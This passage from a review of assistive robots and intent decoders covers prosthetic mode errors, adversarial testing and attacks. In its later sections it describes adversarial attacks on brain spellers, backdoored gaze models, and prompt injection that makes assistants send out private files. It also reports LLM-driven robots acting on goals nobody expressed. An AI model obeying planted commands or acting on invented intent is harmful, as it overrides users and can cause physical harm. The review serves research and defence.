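The knee pushed or gave way much more than the wearer expected. The team proposed judging recognisers by these "critical errors". Plain accuracy can mislead, because a recogniser that often errs while the leg is swinging may be safer than one that rarely errs but does so mid-stride, when the wearer's full weight is on the knee.

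The leg can also switch to the right mode at the wrong moment. In *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) had two amputees and five able-bodied people each walk between a level floor and an 8-degree ramp 120 times. The leg switched modes at one of ten points in the two strides around the change of surface. In general, nobody felt unsteady if the leg switched at any point from just before the prosthetic foot left the old surface to when it landed on the new one. Switching earlier or later upset some people's balance, but everyone completed every crossing without stopping.

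That is fairly reassuring about ramps, but it doesn't settle the question for stairs, because the prototype knee couldn't bend far enough for natural stair climbing. Zhang and colleagues expect a badly timed switch on stairs to trip people. Every participant also wore a safety harness and had at least ten hours of practice with the leg.

A later experiment shows that even a short fault can be serious if it is strong enough. Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, gave seven above-knee amputees a prosthetic leg whose knee settings went wrong for 200 milliseconds at a time while the foot was on the ground. They based the faults on the difference between the settings for level ground and for ramps, and scaled them for each person until a third felt small or imperceptible, a third medium, and a third large,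 which meant significant instability and a difficult recovery.

Participants then experienced about 160 faults each. They rated only 18% as large, 31% as medium and the rest as small or unnoticeable. The same settings felt milder than they had at first, perhaps because people were learning to recover. Naseri and colleagues note that participants kept changing how they responded. The researchers chose the strength of the faults, so the percentages don't show how often a real leg would unbalance someone.

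Both studies also found that whole-body measurements can miss what the wearer feels. In the ramp experiment, people reported instability in some crossings where their whole-body rotation stayed within its normal range. In the 2023 study, common whole-body measures of balance also stayed largely within normal variation during faults that people clearly felt. Movement around the knee and the way pressure travelled along the prosthetic foot matched their reports more closely. A leg that monitored only its wearer's overall balance could therefore classify its mistake as harmless.

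Real recognisers err often enough for this to matter. *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs*, a 2024 perspective article, puts the best error rates in the low single-digit percentages. At 1%, someone who takes 3,000 steps a day on the prosthesis would experience about 30 errors a day, which the article notes are hard for wearers to understand or compensate for.

Some of the hardest distinctions to make are also among the least dangerous to get wrong. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, from 2025, reports that the start of an upward ramp is particularly hard to tell from level ground because people walk so similarly on both. That similarity also means that using the wrong mode of the two often does little harm. Confusing level ground with a downward staircase is much worse. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics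 and orthotics*, a 2015 review, suggests that this danger may be why many commercial legs made their wearers switch modes by hand.

### When the body produces the wrong input

In the cases so far, the person made the movement they meant to make or didn't mean to give a command at all. But many people who need assistive robots can't reliably produce the input they intend. For example, some people steer a wheelchair or robot by sipping and puffing on a straw, using a sip-and-puff device that distinguishes hard from soft breaths in each direction. If a tired user tries to puff softly but puffs hard, the device correctly records a hard puff and the robot does something the user didn't want.

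Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, treat the intended breath as something the robot has to infer:

$$P(a \mid m) \;\propto\; P(a)\, \sum_{i} P(m \mid i)\; P(i \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the person wants from the robot, $i$ is the breath they intend and $m$ is the breath the device measures. $P(a)$ is how likely the person is to want that action at this point in the task. $P(i \mid a)$ accounts for people forgetting which breath does what, and $P(m \mid i)$ accounts for breaths that come out differently from what the person intended. The formula has the same form as Suresh and Doshi's correction for a faulty sensor, but here the distortion comes from the person's body.

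Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forwards, a hard puff switches its control mode, and the user produces the wrong strength 20% of the time. Just before the device measures a hard puff, the user is 90% likely to want to move forwards and 10% likely to want to switch modes. The probability of a hard puff made by mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability of an intended one is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the chance of a slip is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If the user were 98% likely to want to move forwards, the chance of a slip would be 92%.

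The robot steps in only when it is confident enough. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the actions are equally likely. If the entropy is above a threshold, the robot lets the command through. Below the threshold, it can either block the suspected slip (filtering) or replace it with what the person probably meant (correction).

Ten people tried both versions. Two short tests first measured how well they remembered the commands and how accurately they could produce each breath. The robot used the results to model each person separately. The participants then used sip-and-puff to steer a simulated robot along set paths, moving or turning it in one dimension at a time. The study covered 360 trials, divided equally among filtering, correction and no help.

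Correction was the fastest, got significantly more people to the goal within the 50-second limit and reduced their workload. Filtering was slower than no help. It stopped every wrong mode switch, so users had to work out the right one. Without help, they could keep switching until they reached the mode they needed, which was quick even though it took up to three times as many switches as necessary. Participants nevertheless felt that filtering made them more efficient than having no help.

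The set paths made the robot's job much easier because they determined what a sensible user would do next. At home, someone might leave the expected route on purpose. A robot that relied heavily on its expectations would treat this as a slip and "correct" it, and Gopinath and colleagues remark that users are unaware of the corrections. Their simulations also show that the benefit shrinks when users are unsure which breath gives which command.

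### Remarks that robots take as requests

Robots that run on language models can misread speech as a command that nobody gave, even though speech seems less ambiguous than a twitch or a puff. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, tested four commercial robots: the humanoids Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1, and the robot dog Unitree Go2. In this kind of robot, a large language model interprets what the person says and writes a reply or a plan. A smaller program then translates that output into one of the robot's built-in movements.

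Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways this can fail. In *translation misalignment*, the language model interprets the person correctly, but the smaller program misinterprets the model's output. In one case, someone asked the G1 for Python code containing the words "straight_punch" and explained that the code would only print text. The language model wrote the code correctly, but the smaller program detected the name of a movement in it and made the robot throw a punch.

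In *intent misinterpretation*, the language model mistakes a remark for a request, as when someone mentions a place and the robot sets off for it. In *hallucinated intent completion*, the model understands the remark but adds a goal of its own, as when someone talks about music or a celebration and the robot starts to dance.

The team built a program called TARS, which used other language models to write prompts with no explicit command, tried them on the robots, and kept refining those that worked. In 133,400 runs, it collected 1,388 distinct failures. Nearly half came from robots whose original language model the team had replaced with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, so the table lists these separately.

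| Type of failure | Robots with their own software | Robots with the added Gemini planner |
|---|---|---|
| Translation misalignment | 32 | 46 |
| Intent misinterpretation | 34 | 36 |
| Hallucinated intent completion | 664 | 576 |

Hallucinated completion is the most common failure in both columns, but it is hard to distinguish from misinterpretation, and the paper illustrates both with a robot that starts to move because someone has mentioned a place. Combining the two is safer. In 94% of the failures, the language model inferred a wish that the person hadn't expressed. In the terms used for other assistants, this is a wrong human model, because the robot assumes that people who talk to it want it to do something.

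The robots differed in how readily they acted on the test prompts. The Go2 acted on more than 99% of them, because its normal settings make it respond to almost any input. The G1 acted on at most 43%. The K1's results depended on its personality setting. With the same 19 movements available, the "Ella" personality produced no failures and "Alien" produced 140.

These rates don't measure how often a robot would misbehave in ordinary conversation, since TARS was searching for prompts that triggered it, including poems and strings of emojis. Some triggers were also unreliable. On the X2, between 78% and 100% of the candidates worked again in later sessions, depending on which model had written them, but on the Go2 only 4% to 50% did. A triggered command also doesn't always produce movement. In a check on the G1, the robot couldn't carry out 855 of 1,783 commands, for example because it was sitting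 down when the command was to walk.

The triggers didn't depend entirely on their exact wording. Ten that worked on the G1 produced the same action 72% of the time when Huang and colleagues repeated them exactly, and 50% of the time when they reworded them without changing the meaning.

A wake phrase, the spoken equivalent of the finger snap, would help only when people are talking to someone else, and these remarks were addressed to the robot. Asking for confirmation is more promising, but it depends on when the robot asks. The Go2 is supposed to check with its user before it leaps forwards, a move that could injure someone in front of it. But it asks only if the language model detects a request for something dangerous. When a harmless remark triggered the leap, the model detected no such request, and the robot jumped without asking. A check just before the motors start would apply to any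 leap, whatever had caused it.

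## A scratching robot that fails when people move in ordinary ways

Some assistive robots learn how to respond to a person's actions through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with a numerical reward. They have no separate step that turns a signal into a command. Such a robot's human model consists of the patterns of behavior it learned from the people it trained with. Those patterns are hard to inspect, so the practical way to find the gaps is to test the robot with people who move differently.

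*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a test for a simulated robot that scratches itches. The robot succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with, but failed badly with others who moved in much the same way.

### An itch that only the person can locate

The simulated person sits in a chair with a robot arm mounted on it. They have an itch in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and the robot has to infer which from their movements. In the terms used earlier, this is an assistance game, with a shared reward for scratching the right place and a shared penalty if the robot touches the person anywhere else. The robot succeeds if it makes about four seconds of useful contact in a 15-second attempt.

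The researchers used only simulated people in training. They first trained a simulated person and a robot together, so that each learned habits that suited the other. They then froze the person's behaviour and trained a new robot to assist that one person. Repeating the process from different random starting points produced simulated people who moved differently, so the habits that the robot learned to rely on were partly accidental.

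### How the search works

One way to test the robot is to train another simulated person to make it fail. The project page for *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* describes one that learned to hide its arm where the robot could not reach it. Real users are unlikely to do that, so we learn little about the robot from this failure. In a more worrying case, a simulated person jerked its arm slightly, which sent the robot flailing and spinning.

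He and colleagues' method, RIGID, looks for failures of the second kind. It starts from 40 recordings of the original simulated person receiving help, ten minutes in all, which define normal behaviour. It then trains a new simulated person to lower the robot's reward, while the robot's own program stays fixed. Alongside, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell the new person's behaviour from the recordings. The better it can tell them apart, the larger the penalty for the new person, whose training objective is

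$$\tilde\pi_H = \arg\max_{\pi'_H}\left[-R(\pi_R, \pi'_H) - \lambda\, D(\pi'_H \,\|\, \pi_H)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the original person's behaviour, $\pi'_H$ is a candidate for the new person's, and $\pi_R$ is the robot's. $R$ is the reward that the robot and the new person earn together, and $D$ is the distance from normal behaviour, which the discriminator estimates. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving unnaturally.

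Suppose hiding the arm lowers the robot's reward by 8 points and has a distance of 4, while a small jerk lowers it by 5 points and has a distance of 1. Normal movement doesn't lower the reward and has a distance of 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$, hiding the arm scores 8 − 2 = 6 and the jerk scores 4.5, so the new person learns to hide the arm. At $\lambda = 2$, hiding scores 0 and the jerk scores 3, so they learn to jerk. Above $\lambda = 5$, both score below 0, so they move normally.

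RIGID trains a new simulated person for each of many values of $\lambda$, from 0.00001 to 10. Behaviour often changes abruptly between two values, as it does at 1 and 5 in the example. RIGID therefore finds the largest jump in naturalness and tries more values around it. One curve takes 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time.

### Reading the curve

Each trained person is a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how often the discriminator misclassifies their behaviour as the original person's, and the vertical axis shows how badly the robot performs with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. A line through the outermost points shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. For a robust robot, the line is high only at the unnatural end and drops sharply as movement becomes more natural.

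The area under the curve summarises this in one number, and a smaller area is better. When both axes run from 0 to 1, the area equals the curve's average height, which is how badly the robot does with the worst person found at each level of naturalness, averaged over all levels. This average gives people who hide their arms as much weight as people who behave almost normally, so a robot could reduce its area by doing better with the least natural behaviour, where improvement matters least. He and colleagues also warn that a small area can conceal rare dangerous behaviour, and recommend looking at the whole curve.

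RIGID found many failures in robots with standard training at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some of the failures the paper illustrates, the robot hit the person's head. Theorems about inferring goals also show that small departures from expected behaviour can do great damage, but RIGID finds specific harmful departures by testing.

The simulation has no camera that could misread the person, so these are failures of the human model in a broad sense. It is less clear whether they are failures of intent inference, because the study does not distinguish a robot that reaches for the wrong itch from one that identifies the right one but loses control of its arm when the person moves unexpectedly. Unlike CASA, which backs off when no known goal fits, the robot has no rule for backing off when a person's behaviour is unfamiliar.

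### Testing the curve on people

He and colleagues tested in virtual reality whether people could find worse failures than RIGID had. They used two robots whose training differed only in its random starting point. Eight novices let the robots scratch them, and then an expert, one of the researchers, tried to make the robots fail. For the same naturalness score, RIGID had found worse failures than any of the nine people did. The expert also found the robot with the larger area under its curve easier to break, since merely extending an arm could make that robot rotate out of control.

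He and colleagues take this as evidence that the curve encloses all the failures people could produce, but nine people cannot establish that. The novices had watched three successful interactions and been told to move similarly in their own way, which kept them close to normal behaviour. The only person trying to cause failures already knew the system well. A larger group, or one that used the robot for weeks, might find worse failures.

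A second check tested whether the naturalness scores match human judgement. Fifteen people saw the original simulated person's movement beside two still images, one from RIGID and one from a novice with a similar score, and chose the image closer to the original. They found little difference between the two. Two more groups of five people rated 30 pairs of movements each, and their ratings supported the scores on both axes.

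These checks show that the discriminator measures resemblance to the simulated person reasonably well, but not that real people with an itch would move like that, because nobody asked the participants that question. Still images also cannot show a sudden jerk. The discriminator similarly scores each moment separately, so a movement that looks odd only as a whole could pass as natural.

### Does training for robustness help?

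The researchers then compared four ways of training the robot. The success rates in the table are for ordinary, cooperative simulated people.

| Training | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

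The second method, adapted from work by Czempin and Gleave, trains the robot with three simulated people who have different habits. This reduced the area by 7%, but the robot now failed about one time in six with people who moved in the expected way, so they would be better off with the standard robot.

PALM comes from the same group's *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), which set out to make assistive robots work with new people. In this comparison, the robot trained with itches anywhere on both arms and learned to summarise the person's recent movements. It scored worse than standard training on both success and area, although the text of the RIGID paper describes the existing robust methods as improvements. Training with varied cooperative partners evidently does not guarantee that a robot meets the movements that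 make it fail. The difference in area is small, though, and the comparison gives no margins of error. Changing only the random starting point also changed the area for the standard robots, so PALM may be no worse than standard training, but the table offers no evidence that it is better.

Retraining on the failures worked best. The researchers took the simulated people with naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and selected those who had lowered the robot's reward the most. They then continued training the standard robot, with these people as its partners 15% of the time. The area fell by a quarter, and the robot still succeeded every time with the ordinary simulated person. In an older approach, the robot fails with real users and learns from their corrections, which is unsafe when a failure may mean hitting someone on the head.

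The result is still weaker evidence than it looks. RIGID supplied both the extra training cases and the final score, so the retrained robot had been trained on the kind of case used to test it. He and colleagues do not report whether it did better with the novices or the expert. An area of 0.473 also means that many failures remain.

### Whose movements count as natural

The study's main weakness is that it counts movements as natural if they are hard to distinguish from 40 recordings of a simulated person. If a real user has a tremor that makes every reach jerky, the discriminator may class their ordinary movements as unnatural. The robot's failures with that user would then fall at the end of the curve that the researchers consider less important, along with its failures when a person hides their arm.

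He and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say the method would work equally well with recordings of real people. They add that many care tasks have a standard movement, such as extending an arm to get dressed, so there is usually a normal pattern to record. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't make the areas in the table apply to real people. Using recordings of healthy volunteers would also leave the same problem for anyone who moves differently from them.

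Later simulations have made the person more varied or more realistic. *Assistax* (2025), a collection of simulated care tasks, provides thousands of pretrained partners and can give the simulated person tremors, weak joints, a limited range of motion and different preferences about how to do the task.

In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained simulated people on motion recordings of six real people, using a discriminator to reward natural movement and a second reward for variety. A robot then learned to lift the simulated people from a chair. A robot trained with both full-strength people and people with a quarter of that strength helped 95.7% of simulated people to stand, compared with 90.3% for a robot trained only with full-strength people.

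Unlike RIGID, this method trains the simulated person to cooperate and discards failed attempts, so the robot gets little practice at recovering when something goes wrong. In a first physical test on a manikin, the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough. After further training on five real demonstrations, it helped one able-bodied person stand.

Another way to keep a search for failures realistic is to limit which partners it can produce. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, trained a network to imitate many cooperative players of a cooking game and then froze it. Their search can choose only among players that this network can generate, and it looks for those with the highest regret:

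$$\text{Regret} = V(\pi_P, \pi_P) - V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

$V(\pi_P, \pi_P)$ is the score when the simulated player $\pi_P$ plays with a copy of itself, and $V(\pi_P, \pi_C)$ is the score when it plays with the assistant in training, $\pi_C$. A player who does badly with everyone has low regret. When the researchers searched only for the lowest joint score, they got players who stood still in a corner.

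A similar rule would suit the scratching robot. Regret would be zero for a person who hides their arm from every robot, and high for a person whose small jerk makes only this robot fail. It would have to be measured against the best possible robot for that person, since a person can't play the robot's part. In tests with 40 real people, the kitchen assistant did 38% better than the previous best method on the harder of two layouts, and about the same on the other. The simulated players had learned from simulated players, so the gain with real people is encouraging, but moving a character around a kitchen is much simpler than moving an arm.

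### Real arms that move

Recent tests of physical robots use movements that researchers or participants choose, so they show how ordinary movement affects a robot but not how bad the worst case is. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a robot that had learned in simulation to pull a sleeve onto a motionless arm. They recorded 192 attempts with eight people who moved their arms, then used the recordings to retrain the robot with force measurements as well as camera images.

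The retrained robot then dressed 12 people in clothes it had not handled before. Across 168 attempts, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. It covered 86% when people improvised their movements, but only 60% when they lowered their arm. The researchers suggest two reasons for the drop. The sleeve hid most of the lowered arm from the camera, which is a perception problem, and people also pulled down harder than anyone had in the training data.

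In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a dressing robot handle arm movement after training it only on demonstrations with still arms. The robot compares successive camera images of the bare part of the arm to estimate how the arm has shifted, then adjusts its planned path to match. In tests with nine people, it dressed the whole arm when they waved or moved the arm up and down, side to side, or back and forth. It covered 77% of the arm when they used a phone and only 50% when they reached out to receive an object. Without the adjustment, it covered 60% during the reach, although each of these figures rests on few attempts. Tracking the arm apparently helps more with repetitive movements than with a purposeful reach.

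In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot entirely in simulation to make three scratching passes along a person's forearm. The arm did not move during training, and the robot was given the places to scratch, so it did not have to infer a goal. In simulated tests it reached 92% of its targets, whether the arm stayed still or shifted by 2 to 3 centimetres during the second pass. With 12 real people it reached 79% when they kept still and 63% when they moved their arm once, as far as they liked. The simulated and real tests counted success slightly differently, and the real movements may have been larger, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that movement made no difference.

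## Deliberate attacks on systems that decode intent

He et al. searched for movements that make an itch-scratching robot fail so that they could retrain it. An attacker can run the same kind of search to exploit the failures, and isn't limited to movements a person could make, because altering the signal on its way to the machine may be enough. Researchers call a small change to an input, chosen to make a system misread it, an adversarial perturbation.

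These attacks do the most harm to people who have no other way to correct the machine. A brain-computer speller lets someone type by paying attention to letters on a screen, and some people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, cannot communicate effectively any other way. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* that tiny changes to the recorded brain signals could make such a speller type almost anything an attacker chose.

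### How a speller finds the letter

One common type, the P300 speller, shows 36 letters and symbols in a six-by-six grid. The user stares at one letter while the rows and columns light up one at a time in random order. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). When the user's letter lights up, the voltage rises briefly about a quarter to half a second later. This rise, called the P300, follows rare events that a person is watching for.

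After each flash, the program estimates whether the next 0.6 seconds of the recording contain a P300. One row and one column should stand out, and the user's letter is where they cross. A single response is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity, so the speller runs through all 12 rows and columns several times and combines the results. With 15 repeats, this takes 31.5 seconds per letter. Cutting the repeats to five reduces the time by two-thirds, but in the recordings Zhang and colleagues used, it also reduced accuracy from 91% to 64% for one person and from 93% to 79% for the other.

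### Replacing the letter

The attack adds a fixed pattern to the recording so that the row and column the attacker chose appear to contain the P300. The attacker doesn't need to know which letter the user wants. The table shows how often the speller typed the right letter under ordinary conditions, with random noise as strong as the attack, and under the attack.

| Person and repeats | Right letter, no interference | Right letter, random noise | Right letter, attack | Attacker's letter, attack |
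|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 | 64% | 65% | 7.2% | 82.5% |
| A, 10 | 85% | 84% | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| A, 15 | 91% | 92% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| B, 5 | 79% | 79% | 10.7% | 71.3% |
| B, 10 | 91% | 89% | 6.1% | 86.0% |
| B, 15 | 93% | 91% | 4.9% | 90.7% |

Even the few characters still spelled correctly at 15 repeats overstate the user's control. Zhang and colleagues tried each of the 36 characters as the attacker's target, so the attacker and the user had the same target in 1 of 36 cases, or 2.8%. These matches account for at least half of the correct characters.

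Extra repeats protect the user against ordinary noise, but here they helped the attacker. A simplified model shows why. Suppose the speller adds up its evidence over $n$ repeats and has to choose between the user's row and the attacker's. With each flash, the user's attention adds $s$ to the evidence for their row, the attack adds $p$ to the evidence for the other, and both vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker's row wins with probability

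$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(p-s)\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ exceeds $s$ by about $0.7\sigma$, the attacker's row wins 69% of the time after one repeat, 87% after five and 97% after 15. If $p$ falls short of $s$ by the same amount, those chances are 31%, 13% and 3%. Repetition favours whichever signal is stronger, just as averaging photographs left a robot's bias towards head direction intact.

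### Why random noise did so little

Since random noise of equal strength barely affected the speller, the attack must owe its success to its shape. Suppose a decoder turns a recording $x$, a list of $N$ numbers, into a score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds the weight it gives each number. A disturbance $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. For a disturbance of a given strength, the largest possible change and the typical change from random noise are

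$$\|w\|\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\|w\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A designed pattern pushes every number in the direction that helps the attacker, whereas most of the effect of random noise cancels out because it pushes numbers in both directions. Each 0.6-second stretch held 144 readings from each of 64 electrodes, or 9,216 numbers, so in this simple model a designed pattern moves the score 96 times as far as random noise does. The real advantage was probably smaller, because neighbouring readings resemble each other and the speller's decoder isn't strictly linear.

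The contrast shows that a decoder can tolerate noise and still be easy to fool. A manufacturer who tested a speller only with random interference would learn almost nothing about this weakness. Inspecting the recordings might not reveal an attack either, because the pattern had only about 5% to 9% of the brain signal's amplitude in the stretches it altered, and the recordings looked nearly identical before and after it was added.

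The contrast was less sharp for a second type of speller, in which each of 40 characters flickers at its own rate. The brain's electrical activity follows the flicker that the user is looking at, and the program looks for the character whose rate matches best. Random noise again did little, but interference at a single randomly chosen frequency reduced one person's accuracy from 80% to 48%. Some interference that nobody designed can therefore disrupt this speller, though it doesn't let anyone choose which character the speller types.

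Zhang and colleagues attacked this speller using recordings from the eight people, out of 35, for whom it worked best. For six of them, the attacker's character appeared between 75% and 100% of the time. For the other two, it appeared 58% and 17% of the time. The researchers attributed these lower rates to individual differences.

### What the attack assumed

Zhang and colleagues worked with stored public recordings, so they could add the pattern directly to the data. They also had earlier recordings from the same user, knew how the decoder worked, and knew exactly when each row and column lit up. The attack on the P300 speller depended heavily on timing. When the pattern arrived late, the speller quickly went back to producing the user's intended letters, so hiding the timing of the flashes might offer some protection. The attack on the flicker speller tolerated delays much better, so that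 defence would be less useful there.

The attack was in one respect more practical than earlier ones because Zhang and colleagues fixed its pattern in advance. Many earlier attacks needed the complete signal before they could compute a change to it, and by then a live speller would already have typed the letter. The researchers also suggest that an attacker might be able to build such a pattern from other people's recordings.

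The attack also succeeded on recordings from eight people with ALS, although the main article gives no success rates for them. This success makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to two people's brain signals, but it doesn't show what would happen to a patient using a speller at home.

A live user would at least see the wrong letters appear. Someone who could speak would complain and stop using the speller. Someone who can't speak would have to type any correction through the same decoder. Zhang and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for such a user: the attacker changes what they say and they can do nothing about it, or they give up and their doctors conclude that they are unable to communicate. Earlier that year, Dutta (2020) had warned in *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers for Communication* that electromagnetic noise might turn a user's "no" into a "yes". Dutta called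 for better shielding and for decoders that check for features unique to each user's brain signals.

### Gaze estimators with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also tamper with a decoder before anyone uses it. Good gaze data are hard to collect, so developers often use public datasets or models that others have trained. Either can carry a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Without the trigger, the model is about as accurate as a clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor.

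In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with four people who looked at each corner of a monitor in turn. While they wore the trigger, a small everyday object on the face, the model's estimates stayed within two degrees of the attacker's chosen direction on average, wherever the participants looked. The estimates followed their eyes again once they took it off.

The attacker must get bad data or a bad model to the developer, and the trigger must be in view later, but nobody has to break into the device while the person is using it. With an assistive arm, the user could look at a pill bottle while the arm reached for whatever lay in the direction the attacker had chosen.

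Du and colleagues also built a defence, SecureGaze, which looks for a small change to face images that makes a model give nearly the same gaze direction for everyone. A model with a backdoor needs a much smaller change than a clean model does. Defences for models that choose from a list of labels can test each label in turn, but gaze can point in infinitely many directions, so SecureGaze minimises the spread of the model's answers without specifying a direction.

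The detector classified 92.5% of models correctly on one gaze dataset and 94.5% on the other. It missed only one of 200 models with backdoors but wrongly flagged five of 40 clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor and these rates held, only about 7% of the models it flagged would actually have one. That may be tolerable, because checking and repairing a model took about 14 minutes in total.

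SecureGaze repairs a model by adding its reconstruction of the trigger to images with known gaze directions and training the model to predict those directions. On one dataset, this reduced errors on images with the trigger from 14–16 degrees to 2.5–4.1 degrees. The repaired model also tracked the gaze of the four participants while they wore the object.

Du and colleagues then tested an attack designed to evade their defence. Detection accuracy fell to 67.5%, but the model's gaze estimates now missed the attacker's chosen direction by 10.8 degrees on average. They therefore considered the attack ineffective, which is reasonable if the attacker wants a particular direction. But the estimates also missed the person's real gaze by 12.8 degrees, or about 14 centimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres, which is easily enough to send an arm to the wrong object. That might be enough for an attacker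 who only wants the arm to fail. SecureGaze also needs a small set of trustworthy gaze data, and it may miss large triggers.

### Muscle signals and body posture

A prosthetic hand can misread its wearer when a socket shifts or a muscle tires. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) describes a way to cause such errors deliberately, using radio signals that interfere with a muscle-sensing armband before it digitises its readings. The attacker has to be within a few metres and have full knowledge of the gesture classifier. The paper reports that, at close range, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 58.3% and the classifier output the attacker's chosen gesture 25.2% of the time.

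These figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Xie describes live transmissions to an armband, but takes the gestures from an existing dataset and doesn't say how many people were tested. The paper reports the same accuracy, 58.3%, for two different transmission strengths. The discussion gives the accuracy under attack as 39.5%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points. Xie proposes shielding, monitoring for unusual signals and training the classifier on altered data, but tests none of these.

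The general idea is still plausible, because wires and circuits can pick up radio signals. Xie cites an earlier attack called Brain-Hack, which used radio to inject false brain waves into an EEG system. Muscle signals are hundreds of times stronger than brain signals, which makes them much harder to drown out. To get around this, Xie proposes a weak disturbance tailored to the classifier, but the paper's evidence that this works is the part in doubt.

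In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) attacked models that receive the positions of 15 of a person's joints over time and predict how a partner should respond. After small changes to these positions, a model predicted a punch in response to an offered handshake in one example, and a handshake in response to a punch in another.

With full access to a model, Koren and colleagues could produce almost any reaction they chose. They also tested attacks built for one model on another that they treated as unknown. These attacks worked more than 80% of the time in one direction and about 30% when the models' roles were swapped, so keeping a model secret offers uneven protection. An attack counted as successful if the predicted movement was close enough to the intended reaction, by a standard based on an informal survey of 82 people.

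The researchers tested the attack only on recorded data from seven people, so no robot hit anyone, and they tested no defence. They concede that a person is extremely unlikely to make the altered movement by accident. RIGID's simulated people had to produce their movements with a body, whereas this attack edits the coordinates directly, so an attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the model.

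### Text that passes for the user's words

An attacker may not need access to the device to attack a text assistant. An assistant that reads web pages and emails for someone receives the user's words and the pages' words in one stream. Software labels which parts come from the user and which come from a tool such as a web browser. The assistant should follow the user's instructions and treat a page's contents only as information. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command in a page or message, and the assistant obeys it as if it came from the user. This error differs from that of the robots that danced when someone mentioned music, which misread a remark from the right person.

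In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated how language models identify who is speaking. They recorded internal activity while the models processed identical passages under different labels, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from that activity. Because the passages differed only in their labels, the classifier had to rely on the labels' effects. The researchers then applied it to text whose style did not match its label.

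In four models, text labeled as tool output but written the way users write still registered as the user's, with an average probability of 76% to 88%. The models relied mostly on style, even though the label is more reliable, because an outsider can imitate a user's style but can't change the label.

This confusion predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts, planted text contained a command for an assistant to send out a private file. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least strongly as the user's to 70% where it registered most strongly. The command was the same each time, so its content can't explain the difference.

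Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist planted text mainly by recognising familiar attacks. This can work well against ordinary planted commands, which in another of their tests succeeded no more than 2% of the time on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. But it fails against unfamiliar attacks, and it can make an assistant less likely to obey its own user. A model that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as an attack may refuse when the user wants one uploaded. A model that could reliably tell which text came from the user would avoid this trade-off. The measurements of internal activity cover four mid-sized models, so the largest current systems may behave differently.

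The damage can extend beyond files. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an email invitation could make an assistant turn on a boiler. An assistant that controlled a robot arm could presumably receive a movement command the same way.

### How realistic the attacks are

Planted text is the most practical of these attacks, because the attacker only has to get the assistant to read something. A gaze backdoor is also fairly practical, since developers download models from strangers. The speller and posture attacks are harder. Anyone who can alter brain signals inside a computer could probably change the typed letters directly, with much less effort. Subtle changes to the signal make more sense for an attacker who can reach the electrodes but not the computer, or who wants the error to look like the user's own.

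Recorded Future's *Emerging Threats to Neurotechnology*, a security company's report that covers events up to June 2026, mentions one known flaw that would let an attacker remotely disrupt the output of a consumer brain-wave monitor. It describes no case of anyone tampering with a device that decodes intentions. Most of the threats it discusses involve the theft of data and trade secrets.

Medical devices can be attacked remotely, as a researcher demonstrated on an insulin pump in 2011. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) cite this demonstration in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, along with a survey in which seven leading brain-computer interfaces had no encryption. They consider network attacks more likely than physical ones, and expect most patients to face opportunists with little skill and prominent people to attract more determined attackers.

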